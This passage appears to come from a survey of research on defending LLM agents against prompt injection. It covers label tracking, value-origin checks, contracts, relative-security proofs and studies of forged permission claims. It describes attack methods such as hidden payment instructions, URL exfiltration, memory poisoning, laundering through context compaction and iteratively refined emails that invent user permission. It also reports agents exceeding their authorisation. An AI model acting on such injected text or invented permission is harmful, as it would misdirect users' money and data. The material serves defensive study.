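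They measure autonomy in two ways. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy and so need a person. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks that the agent completes. The second measure is the task completion rate with at most k interventions:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (number of tasks)

The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The first agent has no labels and asks for approval before every consequential call.

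| Agent | Completed with no intervention (%) | With at most one (%) | With no limit (%) | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed more than twice as many tasks without help as the ordinary agent did, and needed about a seventh as many interventions. This also changes how to judge the drawbacks of labels. Earlier tests compared a labelled agent that could not ask for help with an unprotected agent that never needed to, but many products already ask before taking consequential actions.

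The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 interventions and FIDES needed 7.8. The FIDES count is lower partly because it completed fewer tasks and failed tasks are not counted, but FIDES also completed more tasks without help (50.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 for PRUDENTIA). On the web benchmark WASP, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions and no attack succeeded, but the users only wanted to post a comment or upvote something, so the planner never had to read untrusted text.

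Kolluri and colleagues ran these experiments without human participants and assumed that users would approve every necessary call and stop every call caused by an injection. Real users who see many requests may begin to approve them without looking, which is a reason to ask less often. But an endorsement covers more than an approval does. If Ines endorses the whole email, the thread quoted below Maria's list becomes trusted too. With ten separate approvals, she would at least see an eleventh request for a payment she did not recognise.

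### Checking the origin of each value

FIDES restricts the planner as soon as it reads anything untrusted. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner read everything and instead checks the values it passes to tools. A hotel page may lead the assistant to try to send Ines's invoices to an outside address, but ROPE blocks that address as the recipient if it appears only on the hotel page.

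ROPE starts with a table of every tool that can change something and every argument through which an attacker could do harm. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted this table from the tools' descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it. When a request comes in, a language model that sees no untrusted text chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. The rule may accept only values that appear in the request, or it may also accept values from a source the user named or from the user's own records. If Ines says to follow Maria's email, for example, a value can come from a message that the mail system has verified as Maria's. Ordinary code then checks that the value appears in an accepted text on its own and not inside a longer string, so a text containing "notevil.com" does not make "evil.com" acceptable.

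Ma and colleagues prove that no value found only in text an attacker could write can reach an argument under such a rule. The proof has three assumptions:

1. The platform's records of who wrote each item are accurate.
2. The user's own records contain only values from trusted sources.
3. The table includes every tool and argument that could do harm.

The agent could break the second assumption itself by saving an attacker's value in a record and later reading it back as trusted. To prevent this, any value the agent writes to a record must pass a rule at least as strict as the rule for using it later. Records that start clean then stay clean throughout the task, because each allowed call leaves them clean. Rewording an injection also never changes ROPE's decision about a given value, because the code never reads untrusted text to make it.

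The theorem covers where a value appears but not why the agent chose it, so an attacker could still lead the assistant to pay the wrong one of Ines's usual payees. ROPE also leaves some arguments unrestricted, such as the body of an email the user asked the agent to write.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. Without an attack, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7 per cent with no defence and 18.3 per cent with DRIFT, the most useful of the other defences that stopped most attacks. With CaMeL, it completed none. Ma and colleagues also used attacks from AgentLAB that spread a harmful task over several steps. These succeeded 28.7 to 71.0 per cent of the time against three undefended models, and never against ROPE. Splitting an attack into plausible steps can mislead a model, but it doesn't change the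 source of the data the attack relies on, such as a bank account number in the attacker's text.

Fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE in 51 cases across all the models and both benchmarks, and all of these cases fall outside the theorem. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply, which recommended a hotel that the attacker had promoted. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely by text that the attacker could write.

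The same strictness prevents some legitimate tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. It cannot distinguish the real account number from one an attacker put in its place, because both would come from the same document.

ROPE also needs a capable model to choose its rules. With three cheaper models in place of Claude Opus 4.8, between 1.6 and 5.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. When those models were forbidden to loosen the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 15.0 to 18.3 per cent of tasks. *SPA* notes that the guarantees of designs with richer records of origin depend on many separate policies being correct and complete, rather than on one uniform rule.

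### Asking what the task endorses

*APEX* (2026) puts the decision about endorsement into a contract, which a language model writes from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and how the agent may obtain each argument. For example, it might allow one booking at the cheapest of the listed hotels. The defence rejects a proposed booking unless it can derive the same hotel from the contract and the recorded tool results.

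APEX also plants unique tokens in places where the agent might pick up information the task does not need. If a token appears in an argument, the agent has used something the contract did not endorse, and the defence blocks the call. This catches some influences the derivation misses. On MCPTox, a test of poisoned tools, removing the tokens raised the attack success rate from zero to 6.45 per cent.

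No attack succeeded against APEX on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56 per cent did on the sixth. One of the five was AgentDojo, where marking untrusted text was enough to cut the success rate to 0.16 per cent, so that result is weak evidence for APEX. Another was part of the Agent Security Bench, where between 9.8 and 51.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against the other defences. Three kinds of adaptive attack also failed against APEX. But APEX cannot fully express a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the contract must be complete before the agent reads the email. Its soundness also depends on the contract matching the request and on a language model choosing correctly when several values fit.

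*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent use more of what it finds. It builds a graph of which texts and actions led to which others, and uses a language model to label each passage as benign or anomalous. Before any action that changes something, it checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the action and whether the action stays within the user's request. The agent could therefore pay an electricity bill using the account number in the bill, while ignoring a note asking for a second payment to someone else.

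In a benchmark of 320 attacks written to fit their context, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent. Without attacks, the agent completed 87.5 per cent of tasks, down from 92.5 per cent with no defence. The attack writers then revised their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS and how it had blocked each one, and 5.9 per cent succeeded. They tested each revision only once, so a persistent attacker might do better. The model that labels passages has to read the attacker's text and can misjudge it. Unlike FIDES, ARGUS therefore offers no guarantee even if its inputs are correctly labelled.

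### Adaptive attacks on outside defences

Most results for defences outside the model come from tests with fixed attacks, which once made filters and trained models look safe. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive attack on Progent. Progent checks tool calls against permissions that a language model writes and may revise during the task. The attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary, authorised step so that that language model would allow it.

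They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent and repeated the test three times. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without a defence and 4.2 per cent with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, but the disguise may also have made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1 per cent of user tasks with Progent and 45.2 per cent without it. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind, but they describe the experiment as one small data point.

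Ma and colleagues ran a harder test with AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites an injection to get past the defence being tested. Attacks on Progent then succeeded more than 12 per cent of the time on two of three models. On Qwen3-235B, the success rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent, while the rate against ROPE barely changed on any model. These results fit the idea that an attacker gains little from rewording when no model judges the untrusted text, since DRIFT uses a language model to judge actions during the task and ROPE does not. However, some of the ROPE team also built AutoDojo, and nobody has yet put all these defences through the same independent adaptive test.

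### What remains to be trusted

Label tracking requires trusting the labels, the policies and the people who endorse data instead of the language model. Narisetty and colleagues consider the labels the least developed of the three. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have forwarded it to others.

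Large systems have many things to label. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) used a language model to draft the labels for its tests, then corrected them by hand. Its main security test assumes the labels are right.

A policy can be wrong even when the labels are right. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues let the agent scroll, hover and open tabs in an untrusted context because they assumed attackers could not use these actions to do harm on the two websites. They also treat a reply to the user as harmless. In one of their examples, the user wanted a password reset link, and the search returned one email from the company's domain and one from an AOL address that resembled the company's name. The agent read the first email and passed on its link without asking anyone. If it had chosen the second, no policy would have stopped it, because it would only have been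 replying to the user.

The person who endorses data needs reliable information about it. An attacker cannot prevent PRUDENTIA from requesting Ines's endorsement, but may be able to influence what she sees when it does. Kolluri and colleagues suggest a screen that shows the data's labels and origin, which the attacker cannot alter, but they leave its design to future work.

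## Proofs that compare an agent with one that ignores injected instructions

Unlike label tracking, which needs someone to write a policy for each tool, relative security tests an agent for leaks without a separate policy. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same task and restrictions but runs on a model that never obeys injected instructions. The agent passes if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) applied this test to 25 small agents and proved that withdrawing certain tools at the right moment is enough to pass it, however much hostile text the agent reads.

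### Why noninterference is too strict

Suppose Ines tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails to ask for a meeting. Noninterference for secrets requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on her private data. The assistant's reply would change if her calendar did, so it violates noninterference by doing what Ines asked, even if nobody has injected any instructions.

Ines could write a policy that permits the release of her calendar, but she would need a new policy for each task. Each policy would also describe what the assistant may reveal, not what an injection adds.

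A simpler test that fails any agent whose model obeys an injected instruction would also be too strict. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant would fail the test, even though the stranger learned only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### An idea from processor security

Relative security comes from research on speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts running that branch before the condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. Attacks such as Spectre recover secrets from those traces by timing later reads.

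*Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares a program on such a processor with the same program on one that never guesses. The program passes if guessing adds no leak. In one example, the program reads the first item of a private array whenever the attacker's input is less than N. If N is 2, a wrong guess can expose that item, but so can an ordinary call with the input 1, so the program passes. If N is 0, only a wrong guess can expose it, so the program fails.

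For an agent, an obeyed injection corresponds to the wrong guess.

### The definition

Dongol's theory covers agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. A trusted program runs the plan, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted text. The model handles the plan's language tasks, such as summarising an email, but it might also follow an instruction it has read and attempt a call outside the plan. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, and its model reads the same kinds of text but treats them only as data.

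For any run τ of an agent, let Sec(τ) be the secrets it reads, Act(τ) the text the attacker supplies, and Obs(τ) the calls the attacker can see, such as messages sent to the attacker. Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

Sec(τ₁) = σ₁, Sec(τ₂) = σ₂, Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) and Obs(τ₁) ≠ Obs(τ₂)

If an attacker writes the same text in two runs with different secrets but sees different results, the attacker can tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair of runs, the reference agent also has two runs that let the attacker tell the same secrets apart. The reference agent's runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the original runs.

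The two reference runs must contain the same attacker text, but it can differ from the text in the original runs. This is why the calendar assistant passes. A genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the calendar, just as the injected command did.

The definition also lets a builder check what a task reveals without thinking about injections. If the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, so does a relatively secure agent.

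### Summaries, meetings and reset codes

Dongol's Leaky Summariser reads the user's account number, then an email, and shows the user a summary. It can also fetch web pages. An injection in the email makes it fetch a page from the attacker's server, using an address that contains the account number. The summariser fails the test because different account numbers produce different addresses, while the reference agent never fetches anything.

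Fenced Summariser has a rule, called a fence, that makes the monitor withdraw the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing, so this agent passes.

Meeting Reply, the calendar assistant, passes for the reason already given. In Reset Code, the same assistant also holds a private reset code from another task, and an injection makes it send that code. This assistant fails because no email could make the reference agent send the code. Both models obey an injection, but the attacker gains something only in Reset Code.

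### Where to place a lock

A plan can also withdraw tools itself, by calling a lock that disables sending for the rest of the run. Dongol compared three positions for the lock:

- **Late Fence** reads the email, then a secret, then locks. It fails because the model can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
- **Middle Fence** reads the email, locks, then reads the secret. It also fails, because in the gap before the lock the model can send private data already in the agent's memory.
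- **Early Fence** locks before it reads the email. It passes whatever the email says and whenever the model obeys it, provided that each injection makes a single call.

Programmers stop speculative leaks by inserting an instruction that makes the processor wait. To keep the program fast, they place it as late as they safely can, which is possible because the dangerous code is already at a known place in the program. Agents have no such known place, because an injection introduces its own dangerous call, which the model can make at any point after reading the injection.

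### Approving a tool or an exact call

A lock would prevent an assistant from answering email, so Dongol also examined approvals. In each round of a conversation, the agent reads an email, the user approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

In Tool Approval, the user's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. The agent fails because an injection can make it use that approval to send private data. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply that the user wanted.

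In Call Approval, the user approves the exact message, so an injected call succeeds only if it sends that same message. The agent passes the comparison if the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, and if the model cannot keep obeying injections forever. It fails if the attacker also sees when messages are sent. Suppose an injection tries to send a private note. If the note matches the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the reply leaves one step early. If not, the reply leaves at its usual time. The attacker can then tell from the timing whether the note and the reply are the same.

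### The fence theorem

The fence theorem generalises Fenced Summariser to every plan that can be written in Dongol's small agent language. The agent is relatively secure if:

1. The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text.
2. Nothing returns those tools later in the run.
3. Each injection makes a single tool call.
4. The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may obey at any step and put any secret into the call, but neither a secret nor a refusal by the monitor may affect when it obeys.
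5. The run ends, and the attacker sees the content and order of successful calls but not their timing or any refused calls.

The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. When the agent takes a step of the plan, the reference agent takes the same step and the monitor gives both the same answer. When the agent attempts an injected call, it must already have read untrusted text, so the monitor has withdrawn the tool and denies the call. The denied call has no visible effect, and the reference agent waits. Every run of the agent therefore matches a reference run with the same secrets, attacker text and observations, so the reference agent also leaks anything the agent leaks.

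This argument does not depend on the amount of hostile text or on the model's failure rate, so small risks do not add up from one email to the next.

The fourth condition probably does not hold for a real language model, because its behaviour depends on everything in its context, including secrets. The argument probably does not need this condition, since the monitor would deny an injected call whenever it came, but Dongol leaves models that violate it to future work.

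The third condition matters more. In Poisoned Variable, an injection overwrites a stored email with a secret without making any call. The plan then sends the secret in place of the email, and the monitor has to allow that call. Dongol proves a second version of the theorem for injections that run whole programs, but it requires the agent to discard whatever those programs write and the fence to cover their reads as well as their calls.

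An assistant that runs all day eventually needs its tools restored. In Stale Loop, each new report from the user restores the sending tool while an old hostile email is still in the context, and the agent leaks. Restoring tools only when the model starts a fresh session prevents this, again provided that the model cannot obey forever. Nothing from earlier sessions may carry over into the new one. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a web page or document planted an instruction in the long-term memory that ChatGPT loaded into every later conversation. Dongol's model of this attack becomes secure if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

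Ines's assistant must email Maria after reading the hotel pages, and a fence on the email tool would also block that message.

### Computer-checked verdicts

Dongol wrote the theory in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, and Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs. Isabelle's check rules out gaps in the reasoning, but the proofs apply to a real agent only if it matches the mathematical one. For example, every tool call must go through the monitor, and outsiders must be unable to write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations does not count as trusted.

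Of the 25 agents, ten pass, nine fail, and the verdict on the other six depends on further assumptions. The agents are small test cases, not models of whole products, and most of the passes cover only the attack in the example.

Allow-List, for instance, may fetch only one newsletter page. It passes against an injection that requests the newsletter and against one that requests the attacker's page. A third injection could request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor would allow only the newsletter request, so an attacker who could see whether that request went out would learn whether the secret is 0.

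Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, fails this comparison because the theory allows for a model that ignores the marks. Assuming that the model respects them would change the result, but whether it does is uncertain.

The agents Tagged Dual LLM and Tagged Branch are both based on CaMeL, but its labels prevent leaks only in the first. In Tagged Dual LLM, a quarantined model writes a reply using private notes and a stranger's email. The monitor refuses to send anything derived from the notes, so the agent passes, but this also blocks honest replies. In Tagged Branch, the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows them, but the agent fails because an injection can make the choice depend on the notes. Explicit secrecy, the guarantee in FIDES, would permit this leak.

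### What the leak test misses

An agent whose monitor denies every call passes the comparison because it reveals nothing. Builders therefore have to measure usefulness separately. The theory also assumes the planner is correct. If the planner misreads Ines's request and sends her calendar to everyone, the reference agent does so too, so the proof does not rule out this error.

An agent can also satisfy relative security while leaking much more than the task allows. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit PIN once and replies "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the PIN itself. The agent still passes, because a stranger could have told any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's substitute text cannot depend on the secrets. The PIN agent fails this version, but agents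 covered by the fence theorem pass it.

Removing a tool can make an agent fail a comparison it previously passed. If the agent's plan sends the attacker a secret by design, an injected web request containing the same secret reveals nothing new, so the agent passes. If the builder then disables the sending tool but leaves web access, the injected request gives the attacker a secret they would not otherwise receive, so the agent fails.

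The theory gives no probabilities, but *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in its language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. Unlike a comparison with a reference agent, noninterference requires a program to make explicit exceptions for any influence its task needs.

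Dongol's theory also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, since they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove a different guarantee for such agents. The planning model cannot read untrusted text until a person or a checking model confirms the exact text at a gate. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool must have been typed by the user or confirmed for that tool. If two runs have the same user input, random choices, gate displays and gate decisions, the planning model behaves identically in both, even if the hidden text differs. The guarantee depends on good decisions at the gate. A confirmation also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, so an address that Ines approves for one email remains approved for others.

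### An equivalent test for actions

An injection can do harm without leaking anything. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains an injected instruction to make an additional payment to the attacker. The payment reveals no secret, so an agent that makes it still passes the leak test, even though the user loses money.

A test for actions has to compare what the agent does, not what the attacker sees. It also has to hold the user's task fixed. If the reference agent could have a different task, almost any injected payment would pass, since some user might have asked for it. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, defines such a test, called relative integrity. Let T(τ) be the trusted inputs in a run, and TE(τ) the trusted inputs and the agent's actions in the order they occur. The test applies to any run τ for which there is another run τ′ with

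T(τ) = T(τ′) and TE(τ) ≠ TE(τ′)

The reference agent must have a run with exactly the sequence TE(τ), though it may read different untrusted text in that run. If it has no such run, something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker's text, changed what the agent being checked did.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys any instruction in the invoice. It fails the comparison if the instruction is to pay an extra £1,000 to the attacker or to delete Bob's email, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either. An instruction to change the payee to the attacker does not make it fail, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice had named the attacker as payee.

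The fence theorem holds for this test under the same conditions. Other defences often pass only one of the two tests. The table includes EchoLeak, an attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data into the address of an image.

| Agent | What the injection does | Leak test | Action test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced Summariser | Attempts a blocked web request | Pass | Pass |
| Agent that sends its user's calendar in reply to every email | Sends the calendar twice | Pass | Fail |
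| Allow-List | Fetches the permitted page unasked | Pass | Fail |
| AgentDojo bill payment | Adds a payment to the attacker | Pass | Fail |
| Copilot in EchoLeak | Puts private data into an image address | Fail | Pass |

Copilot passes the action test because the modelled plan includes an image in its answer anyway, and an email could have supplied the same image address.

A system can pass both tests and still have a serious weakness. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protect accounts with prompts that tell a model to admit anyone who gives the right access code. One short input opened 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes. Dongol replayed the recorded answers with an invented secret record behind each account. The system passed the leak test because an attacker could already use the reference system to test guesses. It passed the action test because someone with the right code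 would also have received the record. But no single input could have opened all 43 accounts in the reference system. Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The system fails this test, but comparing the codes in ordinary software fixes the weakness. The fence theorem also guarantees relative robustness.

Blocking all payments would stop the extra payment in AgentDojo but also prevent the agent from paying the bill. A list of permitted payees would let it pay the bill and block payments to unknown accounts, though an injection could still make it pay a company on the list twice. The action test also does not cover attacks that only stop the agent from working. An agent can also fail the test because of its model's own random choices, since the test does not separate these from other causes of differences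 between two runs.

These tests would detect the hidden command to send away Ines's invoices. They do not apply to Maria's to-do list if the planner has to read the list before deciding what to do. An assistant that ignores the stranger's warning about the forged payment page passes, because its plan contains no step for reporting warnings. An assistant that buys the bad suitcase also passes, because the reference agent reads reviews as data too and would make the same purchase. A test would fail this assistant only if the reference agent could distinguish true reviews from false ones.

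## Acting on claims that the agent cannot check

An agent can ignore every injected instruction and still do harm if strangers supply the facts it acts on. Suppose the organiser of a conference dinner emails Ines's assistant that Ines has approved a deposit and that it is due today. Ines would want the assistant to pay a deposit she had approved, so it is still pursuing her goal if it pays. But the email can't prove that she approved it. The same problem could lead the assistant to dismiss the stranger's warning about the forged payment page, which is true but looks like a hoax.

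### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity in 2004 as a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory from disclosures to everything an agent does. They describe each action with Nissenbaum's five parameters, which for the dinner email are:

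- The sender is whoever made the request, here the organiser or someone posing as the organiser.
- The receiver is whoever gets the result, here the owner of the account that the deposit goes to.
- The subject is the person whose data or interests are at stake, here Ines.
- The information type is the kind of data or action involved, here a payment.
- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the flow acceptable, here that Ines approved the deposit.

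Many known attacks supply a false value for one of these five. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. An agent can also get all five right but still misjudge what they justify, for example because the organiser pleads that the dinner will collapse without the money.

### Emails that differ in one clause

To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. In one, the sender claims that the assistant already has permission to reply. In the other, the sender only remarks that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither email contains the usual wording of an injection.

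They first ran the emails through two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random email with the false claim higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers are built to detect injected instructions, but these emails had none. A classifier trained on pairs of emails with and without the claim could probably learn to spot claims of permission, but not to tell which were true.

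They then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model that was preference-trained to resist injections. In half of the tests, the user asked only for a summary, so the model should never have sent anything. In the other half, the user asked for replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email, as a percentage.

| Model | Summary requested, no claim | Summary requested, false claim | Replies requested, no claim | Replies requested, claim |
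|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The defensive training made unauthorised sending much more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to react to suspicious wording, or prepared it for simpler cases than one in which the system prompt permits some actions, but they tested neither explanation. The false claim added only three or four percentage points, so most of the failures came from models that treated any invitation to reply as permission.

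The training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. On 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, neither model sent an email. But when the user asked for a summary with warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6 per cent.

### Invented permission

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised email in only 0.67 per cent of cases when it read the original false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacking model revise its emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of them, and its first email was enough in 61.4 per cent. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

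Most of the successful emails presented the permission as something the user had written earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a plain claim of permission as the sender's assertion, but it treated these invented statements as the user's own. A role tag that correctly marks the email as tool output does not prevent this error, because the model is mistaken about what the user said earlier.

The system prompt told the agents to send an email directly whenever that seemed appropriate, without asking the user. This made the test harder, because asking the user is the safest response to a doubtful claim. All these models also have successors now.

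In a second version, the attacker was supposed to use only arguments, such as that a delay would cause harm. The attacker succeeded 79.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2 and rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It often broke this rule by claiming permission, so the figure overstates what argument alone achieved.

### Permission that spreads

An agent can misjudge its permissions even when nobody is attacking it. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user allowed an agent to carry out one kind of request from a named person, who later asked for something else. Across 300 scenarios, the agents carried out fewer of these out-of-scope requests if they had first handled between one and ten ordinary ones. The rate fell from 29.9 to 7.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2 to 24.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. The agents still did more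 than 90 per cent of what the user had allowed, so they had not simply become less active. They apparently learned from the earlier requests what the permission was for. An outsider who could shape those requests might make the permission look wider.

An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In 100 scenarios, a colleague emailed to ask for an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outside contact, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A clear sentence from the principal also made a large difference for the drifting investment agents.

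### Two situations that look the same

Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit that applies to any model. Its premises are:

1. In a situation w, the agent observes O(w), which consists of what it has verified and everything else it has read, including its memory and the history of the conversation.
2. The agent takes an action a with a probability π(O(w), a), which depends only on the action and on what it observes.
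3. The action is appropriate in one situation, w⁺, and inappropriate in another, w⁻. The norm that decides this comes from outside the theorem, and the agent need not know it.
4. An attacker can produce the unverified part of what the agent observes in w⁻ by changing only text that the attacker controls, and nothing the agent has verified rules it out.
5. The two situations look identical to the agent, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

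It follows that the agent acts with the same probability, p, in both situations. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the appropriate action with probability 1 − p, so

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

Suppose an assistant receives the same information whether a stranger's claim that a deposit was approved is true or false. If it pays 30 per cent of the deposits that strangers describe as approved, it pays 30 per cent of the fraudulent ones and fails to pay 70 per cent of the genuine ones. Whatever share it pays, at least one of these two errors has a probability of one half or more. A more capable model has the same limit because it receives the same information.

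The proof takes one line once we grant the fifth premise, so how widely the theorem applies depends on how often that premise holds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved that every deployment contains indistinguishable pairs, though they expect such pairs to become more common as agents act with less supervision. The title of their paper overstates the theorem. If the assistant can consult a list of Ines's approvals that no outsider can write to, the genuine and fraudulent deposits no longer look the same, and the theorem does not apply to them.

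### Records that look nearly the same

A forged record may differ slightly from a genuine one. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, extend the limit to this case. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote it, then

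p_L − p_A ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases, the same measure that Pant and colleagues used for hidden states. If TV is 0.2, a system that accepts 95 per cent of genuine invoices must accept at least 75 per cent of forged ones. Fei and colleagues also prove that some system reaches this limit, so the bound cannot be tightened in general. An attacker who copies the format and typical contents of genuine invoices can bring TV to zero.

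When a conversation nears the model's maximum length, the surrounding program has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, the program inserted the summary as a user message. If the summary includes a stranger's words, a defence such as Progent, which derives permissions from the user's request, may treat them as the user's.

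In one test, the user had specified the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one as plain information. After compaction, the permissions written by one model allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases, and those written by another allowed it in 59 per cent. When the same models worked from the user's own words, the permissions never allowed this. The summarising models often marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data. The bound would lead us to expect this, since an account number in a forged notice looks like one in a real notice.

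Fei and colleagues fixed this with a gate that attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages on arrival. The gate later passes only those messages, word for word, to the model that writes the permissions, although the agent still reads the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 episodes from AgentDojo. The gate would also expose permission that an attacker falsely attributes to the user, if the program checks each action against the tagged messages. But it cannot help if Ines tells the assistant to pay whatever account the invoice gives. In that case, the program has to authenticate the source of the invoice.

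### How sure the agent has to be

When two situations do look the same, the agent should weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Suppose that paying the deposit brings Ines a benefit of 10 if the claim is true and a harm of 1,000 if it is false, while doing nothing brings neither. If p is now the probability that the claim is true, paying is worthwhile only if

10p > 1,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent.

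An attacker can influence this probability. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 such claims a year, of which 995 are true. It gains 9,950 from the true claims and loses 5,000 to the false ones, so acting on all of them is worthwhile. If an attacker sends five more false claims, the losses rise to 10,000 and the agent would do better to ignore every claim. Past accuracy is a poor guide because the attacker can imitate the kind of claim that has been reliable.

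How confident the assistant must be also depends on the action. If it tells Ines about the warning and the warning is a hoax, she loses a minute, counted here as a harm of 1. If the warning is true, she avoids a harm of 1,000. So telling her is worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. The theorem still holds, since the assistant will pass on hoaxes that look like true warnings, but those mistakes do little harm. Cancelling the payment without asking her would require far more confidence.

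The same arithmetic gives the value of checking a claim. With a perfect check, the agent gains 10p per claim on average, minus the resources the check uses. When p is 99 per cent, acting without checking loses slightly more than it gains, so a check is worth up to 9.9. When p is 99.5 per cent, acting without checking gains 4.95 per claim on average, so a check is worth at most 5. If an attacker sends so many false claims that only one in ten is true, each check is worth at most 1, and checking may no longer be worthwhile.

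### Giving the agent verified facts

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much verified facts help models. It has 135 pairs of scenarios in which a request is authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. The versions differ only in a fact available to the surrounding program, such as whether it has verified the author of a memo.

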